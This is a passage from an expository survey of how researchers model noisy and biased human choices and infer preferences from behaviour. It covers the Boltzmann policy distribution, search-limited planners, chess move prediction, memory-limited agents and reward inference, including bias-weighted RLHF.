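One fix is to put the noise in the risk preference itself. In a random-parameter model, a person's exponent varies from one occasion to the next, and the person always takes the option that is best under the current exponent. They take the $130 gamble whenever the exponent is above 0.85. A lower average exponent makes this less likely, so the reversal can't happen.

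Nathaniel Wilcox (2011) proposed another repair, contextual utility, in *Stochastically More Risk Averse*. It keeps the softmax but divides the gap in expected utility by the difference between the utilities of the best and worst possible outcomes, here $130 and $0. A low exponent compresses both the gap and this difference.

The table gives the predicted share taking the $130 gamble. In the random-parameter column, the exponents follow a logistic distribution centered on the average shown, with a scale of 0.1. The contextual model uses β = 20.

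| Exponent a | Softmax | Random parameter | Contextual utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 82% | 65% |
| 0.8 | 37% | 38% | 45% |
| 0.65 | 26% | 12% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 29% | 3% | 18% |
| 0.3 | 37% | 0.4% | 8% |
| 0.1 | 43% | under 0.1% | 3% |

If 37% of people take the gamble, a softmax with a fixed β can fit that result with an exponent of either 0.8 or 0.3. People with an exponent of 0.8 should start to prefer the gamble once the chance of winning passes 81%, but those with 0.3 should prefer it only once the chance passes 92%. More choices with different odds would therefore help to separate the two. This would be harder if β could vary as well, because a low β also brings the predictions closer to a half.

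The random-parameter model gives zero probability to choosing a certain $100 over a certain $130, because a utility function with any exponent above zero favours the larger amount. A single careless choice of the $100 would therefore rule the model out, unless the researcher also allowed for slips. Khaw and colleagues tried a version of the model on their students' choices and found that it didn't explain them better than noisy perception did.

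Contextual utility does allow such slips, but it violates IIA. Adding a third option with a very large prize widens the range of outcomes, which moves the odds between the first two options closer to even.

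## Repeated mistakes in tasks with many steps

People can repeat mistakes that have nothing to do with risk. Someone might walk to work for years, out of habit, by a route that takes three minutes longer than the best one. The noisy-rational model allows for this mistake on any given morning, but seeing the person make it doesn't change the prediction for the next morning. Some newer models do use repeated mistakes to update their predictions, either by treating the person as choosing a whole way of behaving or by trying to identify the cause of the errors.

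### Why a habit surprises the model every time

In the trajectory version of the model, the probability of a trajectory is proportional to exp(βR(ζ)), where R(ζ) is its total reward. Suppose a person has taken some actions and is now in state s. The total reward of any trajectory that continues from here is the reward so far plus the reward still to come, and the exponential of a sum is a product. The probability that the next action is a is therefore

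P(a | past, s) = Σₐ exp(βR_past) exp(βR_future) / Σ exp(βR_past) exp(βR_future)

The top sum covers the futures that begin with a, and the bottom sum covers all possible futures from s. The factor exp(βR_past) is the same in every term, so it cancels. The prediction therefore depends on the person's current state and possible futures, but not on their past actions. This derivation assumes that each action leads to a known next state. In *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, Laidlaw and Dragan derive the same result for random outcomes. Predictions from the step-by-step version don't depend on past actions either, because its formula contains only the current state.

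Adding yesterday's route to the state doesn't help the model predict repeated mistakes. The same routes are available today with the same rewards, so each route has the same probability as it did yesterday.

The result assumes that the modeller knows β and the rewards. A modeller who is unsure of β can learn from the person's mistakes that β is low, but a low β means random behaviour, not a habit. Even if the person has taken the slower of two routes on a hundred mornings, the model can't predict that they will take it again with a probability above 50%. A modeller who is unsure of the rewards may conclude instead that the person likes the slower route.

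### Choosing a habit instead of a route

Laidlaw and Dragan keep the exponential formula but apply it to policies. A policy covers every state the person might be in, so it can describe a habit. Their model, the Boltzmann policy distribution, is

P(π) ∝ exp(βJ(π))

where J(π) is the total reward that a person following policy π can expect. Good policies are more likely than bad ones, as before. But the person now draws one policy and keeps to it, so each observed action is evidence about which policy it is. Bayes' rule then raises the probability of the policies that made the observed actions likely.

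The paper's example is a commuter who takes the same inferior route four days in a row. Suppose there are only two routes and two possible habits. A person with the good habit takes the faster route 90% of the time, and a person with the bad habit takes the slower route 90% of the time. If β times the difference in J is 2, the odds of the bad habit start at e⁻², or about 0.14 to 1. Each morning on the slower route multiplies those odds by 0.9/0.1, or 9. The last column of the table shows a noisy-rational model with β set to make the same prediction for the first day.

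| Mornings seen on the slower route | Odds of the bad habit | Chance of the slower route next, policy model | Same chance, noisy-rational model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.14 to 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 1.2 to 1 | 54% | 20% |
| 2 | 11 to 1 | 83% | 20% |
| 3 | 99 to 1 | 89% | 20% |
| 4 | 888 to 1 | 90% | 20% |

The policy model exceeds the 50% ceiling after one observation. It also assigns the full run of four mornings about 54 times the probability that the noisy-rational model does.

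The starting odds matter more when a habit wastes a lot of time. J adds up the wasted time over all future days, so the odds of such a habit can start very low. If they started at e⁻²⁰, the bad habit would become more likely than the good one only after ten mornings on the slower route. Laidlaw and Dragan acknowledge that both models assume people are usually close to optimal, and that both may predict poorly for someone who is very far from optimal.

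### Approximating a distribution over policies

The calculation is short with two habits, but a realistic task has infinitely many policies, because each state has its own action probabilities. Laidlaw and Dragan therefore use a neural network that takes the current state and a list of random numbers, and outputs a probability for each action. Each list corresponds to one policy. In a small test world, an agent carries apples from a tree to a basket and has to get around an obstacle. A list of two numbers was enough for this task. One number controlled which way the agent went around the obstacle on the way to the tree, and the other controlled which way it went on the way back.

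They train the network to maximise

E[βJ(π)] + H

where E is the average over the network's policies and H is their entropy. The trade-off is the same one that produced the noisy-rational formula earlier, but the entropy now measures how varied the policies are, instead of how varied the actions are under a single policy. Nobody can compute this entropy directly. They estimate it with a second network that learns to distinguish the first network's policies from policies drawn at random, without regard to reward. If it can hardly tell them apart, the policies are still varied.

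The random policies also have to reflect how consistent people are. If most policies chose evenly among the available actions, past behaviour would be little help in predicting future behaviour. The researchers therefore chose a setting in which most policies nearly always take the same action in the same state.

For predictions, they sampled 50,000 policies, played each one out in the game, and trained a further network to predict the next action from everything that had happened so far. This requires the reward function but no recordings of people. The network first receives human behaviour as input when it starts predicting a particular person's actions.

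### Overcooked

Overcooked is a video game in which two players share a kitchen and earn points by cooking and delivering soup. Laidlaw and Dragan tested their model on recordings of pairs of people playing in three kitchen layouts. Each recording lasted about three minutes. The models had to predict each action from the current state, and those that could use the player's earlier actions were given those too.

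The noisy-rational model was no better than random guessing in any of the three layouts. The policy model predicted nearly as well as behaviour cloning, which trains a network on recordings of people to predict actions from states. The cloned model had trained on other people's games in the same kitchens, while the policy model could learn only from the current game. In some games, a player took the same suboptimal action each time a certain situation came up. The policy model learned to predict this action, but the noisy-rational model kept predicting a different one.

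Results in an appendix make the comparison look less one-sided. Most of the recorded actions were "stay", which does nothing, so a model could score well just by predicting it. A version of the policy model with no information about rewards seemed to do about as well as the full one, but its predictions were poor once the researchers removed the "stay" actions. The noisy-rational model did better without those actions, but still worse than the policy model and behaviour cloning.

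The researchers also set β = 10 for both models instead of fitting it to the recordings, because noisier simulated players earned almost nothing. A noisy-rational model with a fitted β could not have done worse than random guessing on the data used to fit it, since β = 0 is random guessing. The result therefore applies to one reasonable setting of the model, and a fitted β might have narrowed the gap.

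They then trained robot partners to play with each model of a person. Partners trained with the policy model did better in all three layouts than those trained with the noisy-rational model. But the test used a simulation that imitated recorded human play in place of a real person. Partners that could remember the person's earlier actions did about as well as those that couldn't, so the improvement may have come from practising with many kinds of player rather than from adapting to each one. The researchers suggest that partners with memory may be harder to train.

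### Stopping the search too early

The policy model can learn that a person keeps making a mistake, but it doesn't explain the mistake. An explanation could help predict what the person will do in a new situation. *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (Jacob, Gupta and Andreas, 2023) assumes that people search for a good plan and stop before they finish. Under this assumption, someone whose search ends one move short of a trap will miss it every time.

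They illustrate this with a person in a maze who prefers an orange star to a blue one. The person goes to the orange star when it is easy to find, but to the blue one when finding the orange one takes a difficult search. If the best path is equally long in both cases, the noisy-rational model must predict the same choices in both, because its probabilities depend on what the options are worth and not on how hard it is to work that out.

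In their model, k is the number of steps of search before the person stops:

P(a | s) = Σ P(k) P(a | s, k)

The researchers infer the probabilities P(k) for each group of people and, where necessary, the rewards. Many search methods improve their answer step by step, so a single search of 20 steps also produces the answers for 1 to 19 steps. This is faster than running a separate search for every k.

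The researchers first tested the method on simulated agents in mazes, where it predicted 44% of actions correctly and the noisy-rational model predicted 20%. The agents followed the researchers' own model, so this shows only that the method can recover a search limit when there is one. They also tested it on human data from a colour game and from online chess. In the colour game, one player describes one of three colours and the other guesses which one. Here k is the number of rounds of "what will they think I mean?" the players go through.

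| Human data, and how the researchers grouped it | Inferred search limit | Rival model | No extra search or reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour game, by skill | 84.0% | 83.9% | 83.3% |
| Colour game, by difficulty | 82.7% | 83.5% | 83.3% |
| Chess, by player's rating | 44.2% | 43.8% | 42.1% |

In the colour game, the new model predicts people's choices about as well as a noisy-rational model with an inferred β. In chess, it correctly predicts four more moves in every thousand than another search model, which infers how far players depart from the moves that people usually make. These results are therefore weak evidence that a search limit predicts people better than noise does.

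Jacob and colleagues inferred separate limits for chess players of different strengths and for games at different speeds. The limits rose with the player's rating, the opponent's rating and the time allowed, as would be expected if they measure how much people think ahead. In the colour game, according to the model, the weakest pairs took words literally and stronger pairs sometimes reasoned about each other.

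People can also save effort by planning in larger steps. Cundy and Filan model a person who chooses among familiar routines as well as single actions. For example, a taxi driver might reach a landmark by first driving to a workplace next to it, because the driver knows that route. Once a routine has started, the next few actions follow from it, so past actions again help predict later ones. The observer has to consider every combination of routines that could have produced the observed actions, and the number of combinations can grow exponentially. In Wikispeedia, a game in which people click through Wikipedia articles to reach a target article, this model predicted players' targets considerably better than the standard model.

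### Moves and blunders in chess

Chess offers a way to test whether limiting a good planner makes it err like a person. In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020) made 15 versions of Stockfish, a top chess program, that each searched to a different depth. The versions that searched deepest were the best at predicting the moves of players at almost every level, including relatively weak ones. If shallow search explained human mistakes, the shallow versions should have predicted weak players best.

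This suggests that a search limit predicts human moves only when the model also includes information about which moves people tend to consider. It doesn't refute the search-limit model, because Stockfish evaluates positions by rules that experts wrote, while Jacob and colleagues started their search from a network trained on human games.

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg got much better predictions from Maia, nine networks that don't search. Each network learned to predict moves from the games of players in a narrow rating range, and its predictions were most accurate for players near that range. Maia can therefore learn the mistakes typical of a particular level without a theory of why people make them.

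Serious mistakes, which chess players call blunders, remain hard to predict. *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (2016) uses a simple measure of a position's difficulty, the fraction of legal moves that are blunders. A noisy-rational player with β = 0 chooses moves uniformly at random, so it would blunder at exactly that rate. The noisy-rational model can therefore predict more blunders in positions where a larger share of the moves are blunders. But it can't represent a trap, in which a bad move looks good. If the worst of 30 legal moves appears to win a piece, the model assigns it a probability of at most 1/30, even if most beginners would play it.

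McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg trained a separate network to predict whether a player was about to blunder, and it did significantly better than the simpler methods they compared it with. They also used a network of the same kind to predict, for positions that hundreds of people had faced, whether a significant fraction of those people would make a mistake, and it again did better than the alternatives. This second task is closer to detecting a trap, because it concerns mistakes that many people make in the same position.

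In *Otter*, Tarun Kumar S (2026) revisited whether past actions help predict a player's next move, training a network on 117 million online games and testing three versions of it on 1.1 million positions. The version that saw only the position and the players' ratings predicted 47.6% of moves. Adding the last 20 moves raised this to 52.9%, and adding the clock raised it to 55.2%. The gain was similar for players at every level.

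The evidence is mixed for Tarun Kumar S's conclusion that the main weakness of earlier models was assuming that the current position is enough to predict a move. Maia 2, a larger network by other researchers that also sees only the position and the ratings, reports 53.3% accuracy, slightly more than Otter reached with the move history but without the clock. The comparison is rough because the two networks had different training and test data, but reading the position better seems to help about as much as adding the history. Otter also kept 84% of its total gain with the clock and only the last five moves, so much of the benefit may come from knowing what the opponent has just done, not from learning a player's habits.

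The network also underpredicts blunders, which Tarun Kumar S describes as a limitation of all earlier human chess models. Part of the problem is that researchers score the models on their most likely move. If a player has a 20% chance of blundering, divided among ten bad moves, each of those moves has a probability of about 2%. A model could get all of those probabilities right and still never predict a blunder as the most likely move. To tell when a student is in danger of blundering, a coach can add up the probabilities of the bad moves or train a separate predictor.

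### Acting sensibly on a faulty memory

Some mistakes come from false beliefs. Someone who looks for a phone in the wrong rooms may be searching sensibly, given a wrong memory of where it was. *More Than Irrational* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski, 2025) models such a person as noisily rational given beliefs based on imperfect memory. At each step, the person may forget some of what they saw. They then infer what is probably true from what they remember and choose using the usual softmax formula.

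In one test, a simulated user in a T-shaped maze has to look at an object in a room at the bottom, remember it, and walk to the matching object at the end of one of the two arms. At each step, every stored sighting of the object disappears with a fixed probability, the forgetting rate. The users know their own forgetting rate and plan around it. A user with perfect memory looks once and goes straight to the correct arm. A user with a 40% forgetting rate looks for longer, because a single sighting has only a 22% chance of lasting three steps. If five sightings each have to last three steps, the chance that at least one survives is about 70%. At a 70% forgetting rate, the user sets off, forgets and goes back to check. At 100%, the user guesses without looking.

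An observer who assumes the user has a perfect memory would see pointless waiting and backtracking. The method of Zhu and colleagues infers both the forgetting rate and what the user currently believes. It keeps a set of possible forgetting rates, each with many possible memories, and works out what the user would do in each case. After every action, it gives more weight to the cases that made that action likely. After 45 steps, the average error in the estimated rate had fallen by 90%. Some rates, such as 40% and 60%, were hard to tell apart at first because they often lead to the same actions.

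The researchers then trained an assistant that could do nothing, remind users of what they had seen (for a small penalty), or tell them where to go (for a larger penalty). It mostly did nothing for users with good memories, gave more reminders to moderately forgetful users, and gave direct instructions to users who would have forgotten a reminder immediately.

All of these experiments used only simulated users, who forgot in exactly the way the inference method assumed. The method was also given the rules of the maze. The results therefore show that a forgetting rate can be inferred if people forget this way, but not whether they do. Zhu and colleagues say that their memory model is probably too simple for realistic users.

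### Choosing a human model for an assistant

In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) compared eight human models for training AI assistants in a version of the building game Minecraft. The player is trying to build a particular house, and the assistant has to help without seeing the plan. This is an assistance game, in which a person and an assistant share the same reward but only the person knows what it is. The assistant learns by practising with a model of the person, so if the model predicts people poorly, the assistant can learn to help in ways that don't suit real people.

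The researchers recorded five people building houses in 18 sessions. The table shows four of the eight models. Cross-entropy is the negative average log probability that a model assigned to the players' actions, so lower is better.

| Human model | Cross-entropy, people building alone | House completed after 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Approximately noisy-rational | 12.23 | 99% |
| Planning by AlphaZero, a game-playing algorithm | 6.85 | 100% |
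| Imitation of recorded players | 1.89 | 41% |
| Imitation combined with planning | 1.98 | 75% |
| Real players | – | 80% |

If the logarithms are natural, the noisy-rational model gave a typical human action a probability of about five in a million, compared with about fifty in a million for picking at random from the game's roughly 20,000 possible actions. As in Overcooked, fitting β to the recordings would have prevented a score worse than random, so part of this failure comes from how the researchers trained this version. It assigned far too much probability to efficient building. The imitation model predicted individual actions best, but its small errors added up, and it built much more slowly than people do. Combining imitation with planning made the individual predictions slightly worse but brought the building speed close to that of real players.

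Laidlaw and colleagues also found that an imitation model given a player's earlier actions predicted behavior better than one given only the current state. They suggest that earlier actions indicate a player's skill as well as their habits. The study had only five players, so the exact scores may not carry over to other people, but the gaps between the models are large enough that their ranking is unlikely to change.

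The researchers trained an assistant with each of the eight models and tested it with the others. The models that combined imitation with planning seemed to produce the best assistants, so the researchers used one of these in a study with real players. Each participant built the same house several times, including once alone and once with each of three assistants. Participants rated the assistant trained with this model 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 1.7 for an assistant that had learned by imitating a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human. They also needed significantly fewer building actions with it than alone. The study didn't include an assistant trained with the noisy-rational model, so it can't show how much of this success came from the better human model. Participants were particularly impressed by how the assistant responded to corrections. After a player broke one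 or two misplaced blocks, it would often break the rest.

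## What goes wrong when preferences are inferred with the model

The Minecraft assistant has to use the blocks the player has placed to infer which house the player wants. This is reward inference, so if the assistant's model of how people choose is wrong, the error carries over into the inferred reward. An error in the inferred reward can be harder to notice than a wrong prediction, because nobody can directly observe what the person wanted.

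### From choices back to rewards

Bayes' rule applies to reward functions just as it does to goals:

P(R | choices) ∝ P(choices | R) P(R)

Starting from its prior probability P(R), each reward function R gains or loses credibility in proportion to the probability it gives the observed choices.

Suppose a green machine pays $100 for certain and a red machine pays $130 with an 80% chance. A person who cares only about money, but dislikes risk, uses the green machine in eight rounds out of ten. The observer considers two reward functions equally likely at the start. One counts only dollars, and the other adds $20 whenever the person uses the green machine. With β = 0.1, the noisy-rational model gives these results:

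| Reward function | Chance of choosing green | Likelihood of the ten choices |
|---|---|---|
| Dollars only | 40% | 0.00024 |
| Dollars, plus $20 for green | 83% | 0.0065 |

The observer now believes, at odds of about 27 to 1, that the person likes green. An assistant acting on this belief would choose a guaranteed $90 from the green machine over a guaranteed $100 from the red one, and the person would get $10 less.

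More data makes the error worse. If the person keeps choosing green 80% of the time, the odds against "dollars only" after 100 rounds are more than 100 trillion to 1. But if the observer uses the risk-aware model with the 1992 parameters and the same β, and treats the liking for green as extra money, the original ten choices favour "dollars only" by nearly 2 to 1.

Under this model, a person's dislike of risk can look like a preference for whatever feature the safe options happen to share, such as a color, a brand or a route.

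### Learning from pairs of answers

Developers of language models usually infer rewards from comparisons between two answers. With r for the reward of an answer, the two-option form of the noisy-rational model is

P(A preferred to B) = exp(βr(A)) / (exp(βr(A)) + exp(βr(B)))

The reward model is a neural network that outputs r. Developers train it to minimise the negative log of the probability it gives to the labellers' choices:

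loss = −log P(chosen answer preferred to rejected answer)

Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) point out in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* that earlier work often omits β, which amounts to setting it to 1.

If a fraction q of labellers prefer A, the average loss is lowest when

r(A) − r(B) = (1/β) log(q / (1 − q))

The model limits how often people can choose a worse action, but this limit never shows up as a poor fit because the network can assign any rewards. If 75% of labellers prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant correct one, the network fits their choices perfectly by scoring the wrong answer 1.1 points higher at β = 1. A shared mistake like this distorts rewards even when labellers compare only two answers, unlike near-duplicate answers, which distort rewards when labellers choose among several options.

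The next stage of training can amplify the mistake. Training a language model to earn high reward pushes it towards giving the wrong answer nearly every time, not just 75% of the time, unless the penalty for moving away from its starting behaviour is strong enough to prevent this.

### A short-sighted driver

Researchers can't easily measure these errors in real people, because they have no independent record of what each person wants. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) therefore uses simulated people with preset rewards and errors. It starts from the Bellman update, the standard planning rule, which sets the value of a state to the reward for the best action plus the discounted value of the next state.

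Changing one part of this recipe at a time produced eight kinds of irrational planner. Replacing the choice of the best action with a softmax gives a noisily rational planner. Inflating the chances of good outcomes gives an optimistic one, and stopping the calculation after a few steps gives a short-sighted one.

They scored the observer by log loss, the negative log of the probability it assigns to the true reward function. In small random environments with 64 candidate reward functions, seven of the eight kinds of irrationality had at least one setting that made the reward easier to infer than perfect rationality did. The exception was a planner that transformed gains and losses nonlinearly but left probabilities unchanged. These results assume that the observer knows exactly how the person errs.

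A driving simulation shows how errors can help reveal preferences. Each driver wanted to merge between two slower cars and had one of four levels of preference for speed. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way however much they cared about speed. Drivers who planned three or five steps ahead also merged, except those who cared a lot about speed, who went off the road to overtake.

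| Steps planned ahead | Log loss | Typical probability given to the true reward function |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.690 | 50% |
| 5 | 0.824 | 44% |
| 7 | 1.383 | 25% |

With four candidates, guessing also gives 25%. The most far-sighted driver's behaviour therefore revealed almost nothing about how much they valued speed.

Chan and colleagues also prove that noisy choices can reveal more than perfect ones. Suppose one action has some positive value and another has none. A perfect chooser always takes the valuable action, however much it is worth, but a noisily rational person takes it more often when it is worth more. With enough observations, an observer can infer the value from that frequency, but only if they already know β.

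The advantage disappears when the observer uses the wrong model. Chan and colleagues repeated the inference with an observer who always assumed noisy rationality with β = 10. The observer's inferences were much worse in both the random environments and driving, and sometimes worse than if the observer had ignored the behaviour and kept the prior.

An observer who is confidently wrong can do worse than the prior. If four rewards are equally likely at the start, an observer who learns nothing assigns the true one a probability of 25% and has a log loss of 1.39. An observer who misreads the behaviour and assigns the true reward a probability of 1% has a log loss of 4.6.

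In one grid world, a short-sighted person walks to a nearby reward because they don't plan far enough ahead to consider a larger, more distant one. An observer using the noisy-rational model concludes that the nearby reward can't be worth much less than the distant one.

The observer's β may account for some of the errors in the inferred preferences. With β = 10, the model gives a probability of about 1 in 22,000 to choosing the worse of two options that differ by one point, so it treats almost every choice as deliberate. A lower β would have made the observer less certain.

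However, even an imperfect model of the person's errors can help the observer. In many cases, an observer who knew the kind of error but was wrong about its strength still did better than one who assumed noisy rationality. So did an observer who thought a short-sighted person gradually discounted the future when the person actually ignored everything beyond a fixed number of steps.

### What fitting β can recover

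Ghosal and colleagues tested whether choosing a better β is enough. They first gave each person a known reward function to pursue and found the β that best explained the person's choices. They then used this β to infer an unknown reward function from new choices.

They found that overestimating β does more harm than underestimating it. The true reward function remains among the best explanations at any β if the person never makes mistakes, but a mistake can rule it out almost completely when β is high. If a person choosing between two options takes the one worth $4 less, the true reward function gives that choice a probability of about 2% at β = 1, but only about 4 in a billion billion at β = 10.

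A low β still causes problems when a robot can choose what to ask. In one simulation, people answered comparisons very reliably but gave poor demonstrations. A robot that assumed the same β for both underrated the comparisons and chose worse questions.

Ghosal and colleagues then simulated people with systematic biases in a grid world where each colour of tile had its own reward. They measured regret, which is 0 if a plan based on the inferred reward is as good as the best plan and 1 if it is no better than acting at random. For people who were both short-sighted and overly focused on the most intense moments, the results were:

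| What the observer assumes | Regret |
|---|---|
| Noisy rationality with β = 1 | 0.37 |
| Noisy rationality with a fitted β | 0.11 |
| The person's actual biases | 0.05 |

Fitting β removed most of the avoidable regret here. The standard errors were between 0.08 and 0.12, so the remaining gap between the fitted β and the true model could easily be due to chance.

Fitting β did not help with optimists, who overestimate the chance of good outcomes. Their best-fitting β changed from one reward function to another, so a value learned in calibration did not carry over to other reward functions. For the most extreme optimists and pessimists, all the sampled reward functions explained the behaviour about equally badly.

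A good fit doesn't guarantee correct inferences about preferences either. The noisy-rational model fitted extremely short-sighted people well, with a stable β, but it fitted them about equally well under every reward function the researchers sampled, so the observer could predict their choices without being able to tell what they wanted.

Fitting β has a similar limitation in the example with the two machines. If the calibration task consists only of the choice between them, with dollars as the known reward, the fitted β is 0, so the observer no longer concludes that the person likes green but can't learn anything else either. If the calibration also includes easy choices, the fitted β can be positive, and the observer again wrongly concludes that the person likes green.

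A study with seven real people supports calibrating β. Each person gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five known reward functions. The researchers fitted β on four of the reward functions and tested the inference on the fifth. The fitted β improved inference from demonstrations, which were difficult to give because the controls were slippery. It made little difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. The reported standard errors probably understate the uncertainty because they treat the 35 trials as independent, although each person contributed five.

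Calibration is harder outside an experiment because, as Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge, it requires giving someone a known reward function and asking them to act on it.

### How wrong can the model be?

No model of human choice will be perfect, so it matters how much a small error in the model can distort the inferred reward. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) constructed small biases in behaviour that caused arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward. But they also identified assumptions, which they consider reasonable, under which the reward error is at most proportional to the error in the human model.

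When an action is rare, a small error in its probability can greatly change the inferred values. With two options and β = 1, choosing the worse option once in 1,000 choices implies a value gap of 6.9, while choosing it once in a million implies a gap of 13.8. The second gap is twice the first, although the choice probabilities differ by less than a tenth of a percentage point. If both options always have probabilities of at least 10%, an error of one percentage point can change the inferred gap by at most about 0.11.

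Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, asked which kinds of error leave the conclusion intact. They assume unlimited data and use two standards of success. The weaker standard is that the inferred reward has the same best policies as the true one. The stronger standard is that it ranks all policies in the same order. Their theorems for an observer who assumes noisy rationality imply the following guarantees:

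| How the person really chooses | Same best policies? | Same ranking of all policies? |
|---|---|---|
| Noisily rational, but with a different β | Yes | Yes |
| Some other noise, with the best action always the most likely | Yes | Not guaranteed |
| Sometimes most likely to take a worse action | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed |
| With a different discount rate | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed |
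| With different beliefs about what actions lead to | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed |

An observer who assumes that people always choose optimally has no guarantee of inferring their preferences correctly if the model is misspecified in any way. The noisy-rational model is therefore the safer assumption. The exact shape of the noise in people's choices often doesn't matter, because someone who chooses the best action 60% of the time under bell-curve noise still reveals which action is best.

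But the guarantee doesn't hold when people make systematic errors. If most people take the sure $100, the observer concludes that it is worth more, which is wrong when reward is measured in dollars. The last two rows also apply to the short-sighted person and the optimist from the simulations.

Skalse and Abate require the inferred reward to have exactly the same optimal policies as the true reward. They expect a nearly correct discount rate to give nearly correct results, but leave the analysis to future work.

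Even when the model of choice is correct, the inferred reward may also lead to the wrong policy in a new environment where actions have different consequences. This weakens one of the main reasons for inferring rewards, which is to act well in situations where nobody has observed the person. Restricting the possible reward functions can help, but the observer must justify the restriction.

### Preferences and mistakes look alike

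Learning a person's rewards and errors together from behaviour alone does not avoid these problems. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) showed that behaviour alone cannot separate the two, even if the observer prefers simple explanations.

A planner is the process that turns a reward function into behaviour. Someone who always takes the green machine's $100 might want money and dislike risk. They might instead plan perfectly and want to use the green machine. Or they might hate the green machine and always choose whatever they like least. Each explanation pairs a different reward with a different planner, and all three fit the choices.

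The same construction works for any behaviour. If the reward is one point for each action the person actually takes and zero for any other action, their behaviour is perfectly rational. A planner that minimises the negative of that reward produces the same behaviour, and so does a planner that ignores rewards and is defined to produce it.

Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't rule out these explanations. Once an observer has described what a person does, adding that the person wants to do exactly that takes only a few more words. The true explanation is unlikely to be shorter, because it has to describe both human desires and human biases.

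The observer therefore needs an assumption that can't be derived from the behaviour itself. One such assumption, used in the noisy-rational model, is that people tend to choose what they want. This rules out a person who always chooses what they like least, but it also leads the observer to interpret mistakes that people share as preferences.

Another option is to learn how the person plans from tasks where the rewards are known. Ghosal and colleagues do a simple version of this when they fit β. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried a more ambitious version with a neural network in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*. Chan and colleagues describe the benefit over assuming noisy rationality as very limited, and report that Shah and colleagues blamed the brittleness of the neural network compared with exact planning. If so, the limited benefit is due more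 to the network than to the idea, and better networks might do better.

The approach still requires knowing the rewards in the training tasks. An experimenter can pay participants for each point they score, but participants may also care about finishing early or looking clever. The mistakes they make in these tasks may also differ from the ones they make when pursuing their own goals.

### People who are still finding out what they like

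The cases so far assume that the person knows their own reward function, even if they act on it badly. But someone new to a film service may have to watch a few thrillers before discovering that they like them. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies what an observer can infer from such a person's choices when only the person sees the resulting rewards.

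Suppose first that we know only that the person's average shortfall from the best choice shrinks towards zero over time. An observer can then learn which option is best by predicting that the person's latest choice is their favourite. But no method can reliably recover how much the person likes the other options. If someone watches only thrillers, an observer can never tell from their choices whether they dislike comedies or enjoy them just as much.

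The observer can learn more if the person remains noisy. Abdel Sadek and colleagues consider a person who follows the noisy-rational formula using their current estimates of the rewards, which gradually approach the true ones. The observer counts how often the person has chosen each option and calculates

R(a) = (1/β)(log p(a) − average of log p)

Here p(a) is the share of choices that went to a, and the average is over all the options. Subtracting it sets the average reward to zero, since only differences between rewards can be inferred from choices. If someone picks thrillers 60% of the time, comedies 30% and westerns 10%, the inferred rewards at β = 1 are 0.83, 0.14 and −0.96. Choices the person made early on to try things out still count, but they affect the inferred rewards less as the person makes more choices.

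Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a bound on this method's error. If the person learns quickly enough, the average error shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of choices. The bound is looser when some options are very rare, for the same reason that rare actions made inference fragile above.

The result still depends on knowing β and on the person eventually becoming noisily rational about their true rewards. Someone who never stops overrating long shots doesn't meet the second condition. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that their model doesn't capture the limits of human reasoning, and they leave modeling such people to future work.

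### Giving less weight to biased comparisons

Labellers who compare answers for a language model don't all make mistakes on the same questions. The method in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* therefore gives each comparison its own β:

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(t − D)))

D is a second language model's estimate of the probability that the labeller's chosen answer reflects a cognitive bias. β equals one half when D equals the threshold t, and k sets how sharply β changes around that point. With the researchers' settings for their larger dataset, k = 30 and t = 0.4, β is 0.95 when D is 0.3 and 0.05 when D is 0.5.

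The researchers tested the method on two sets of questions designed to provoke biases. The BRU dataset has 205 questions covering eight biases, such as the gambler's fallacy. After the researchers removed stereotyping, the CogBias dataset had about 29,000 test cases covering 29 biases. They turned each question into a choice between a correct answer and a biased one, and simulated labellers who usually preferred the biased answer.

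They then trained a reward model on these labels and used it to train a language model. The table shows the language model's accuracy on CogBias, which was 42.4% before training.

| Biased labels for each correct label | Fixed β = 1 | Adjusted β |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

With a fixed β, training on three biased labels for each correct one was enough to make the language model wrong almost every time, which is the amplification described earlier. Fixed values of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 did no better. Lowering β for all comparisons mostly stretches the scale of the rewards, so the wrong answer stays ahead.

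Adjusting β helps only if it falls much further for biased labels than for correct ones. Suppose each correct label has β_c and each biased label has β_b, with three biased labels for every correct one. Starting from equal rewards, each label pushes the reward gap towards its chosen answer with a force proportional to its β. The correct answer ends up ahead only if

β_c > 3β_b

With β_c = 0.9 and β_b = 0.2, the correct answer wins. With β_b = 0.4, the biased answer still wins.

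This also explains a result on the smaller dataset. When the researchers set β by how likely the question was to provoke a bias, regardless of the labeller's answer, the language model was correct only 9.4% of the time. Both kinds of label had the same β, so the majority label still prevailed. When β also depended on the chosen answer, the model was correct 54.6% of the time. The test set had only 21 questions, but the difference is too large to be a minor fluctuation.

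The method can't correct a mistake that every labeller makes. Because β always stays above zero, the method can give a biased label less weight but can't treat it as evidence for the other answer. The correction comes only from labellers who avoided the bias. If there are none, the reward model still learns to prefer the biased answer, but more slowly.

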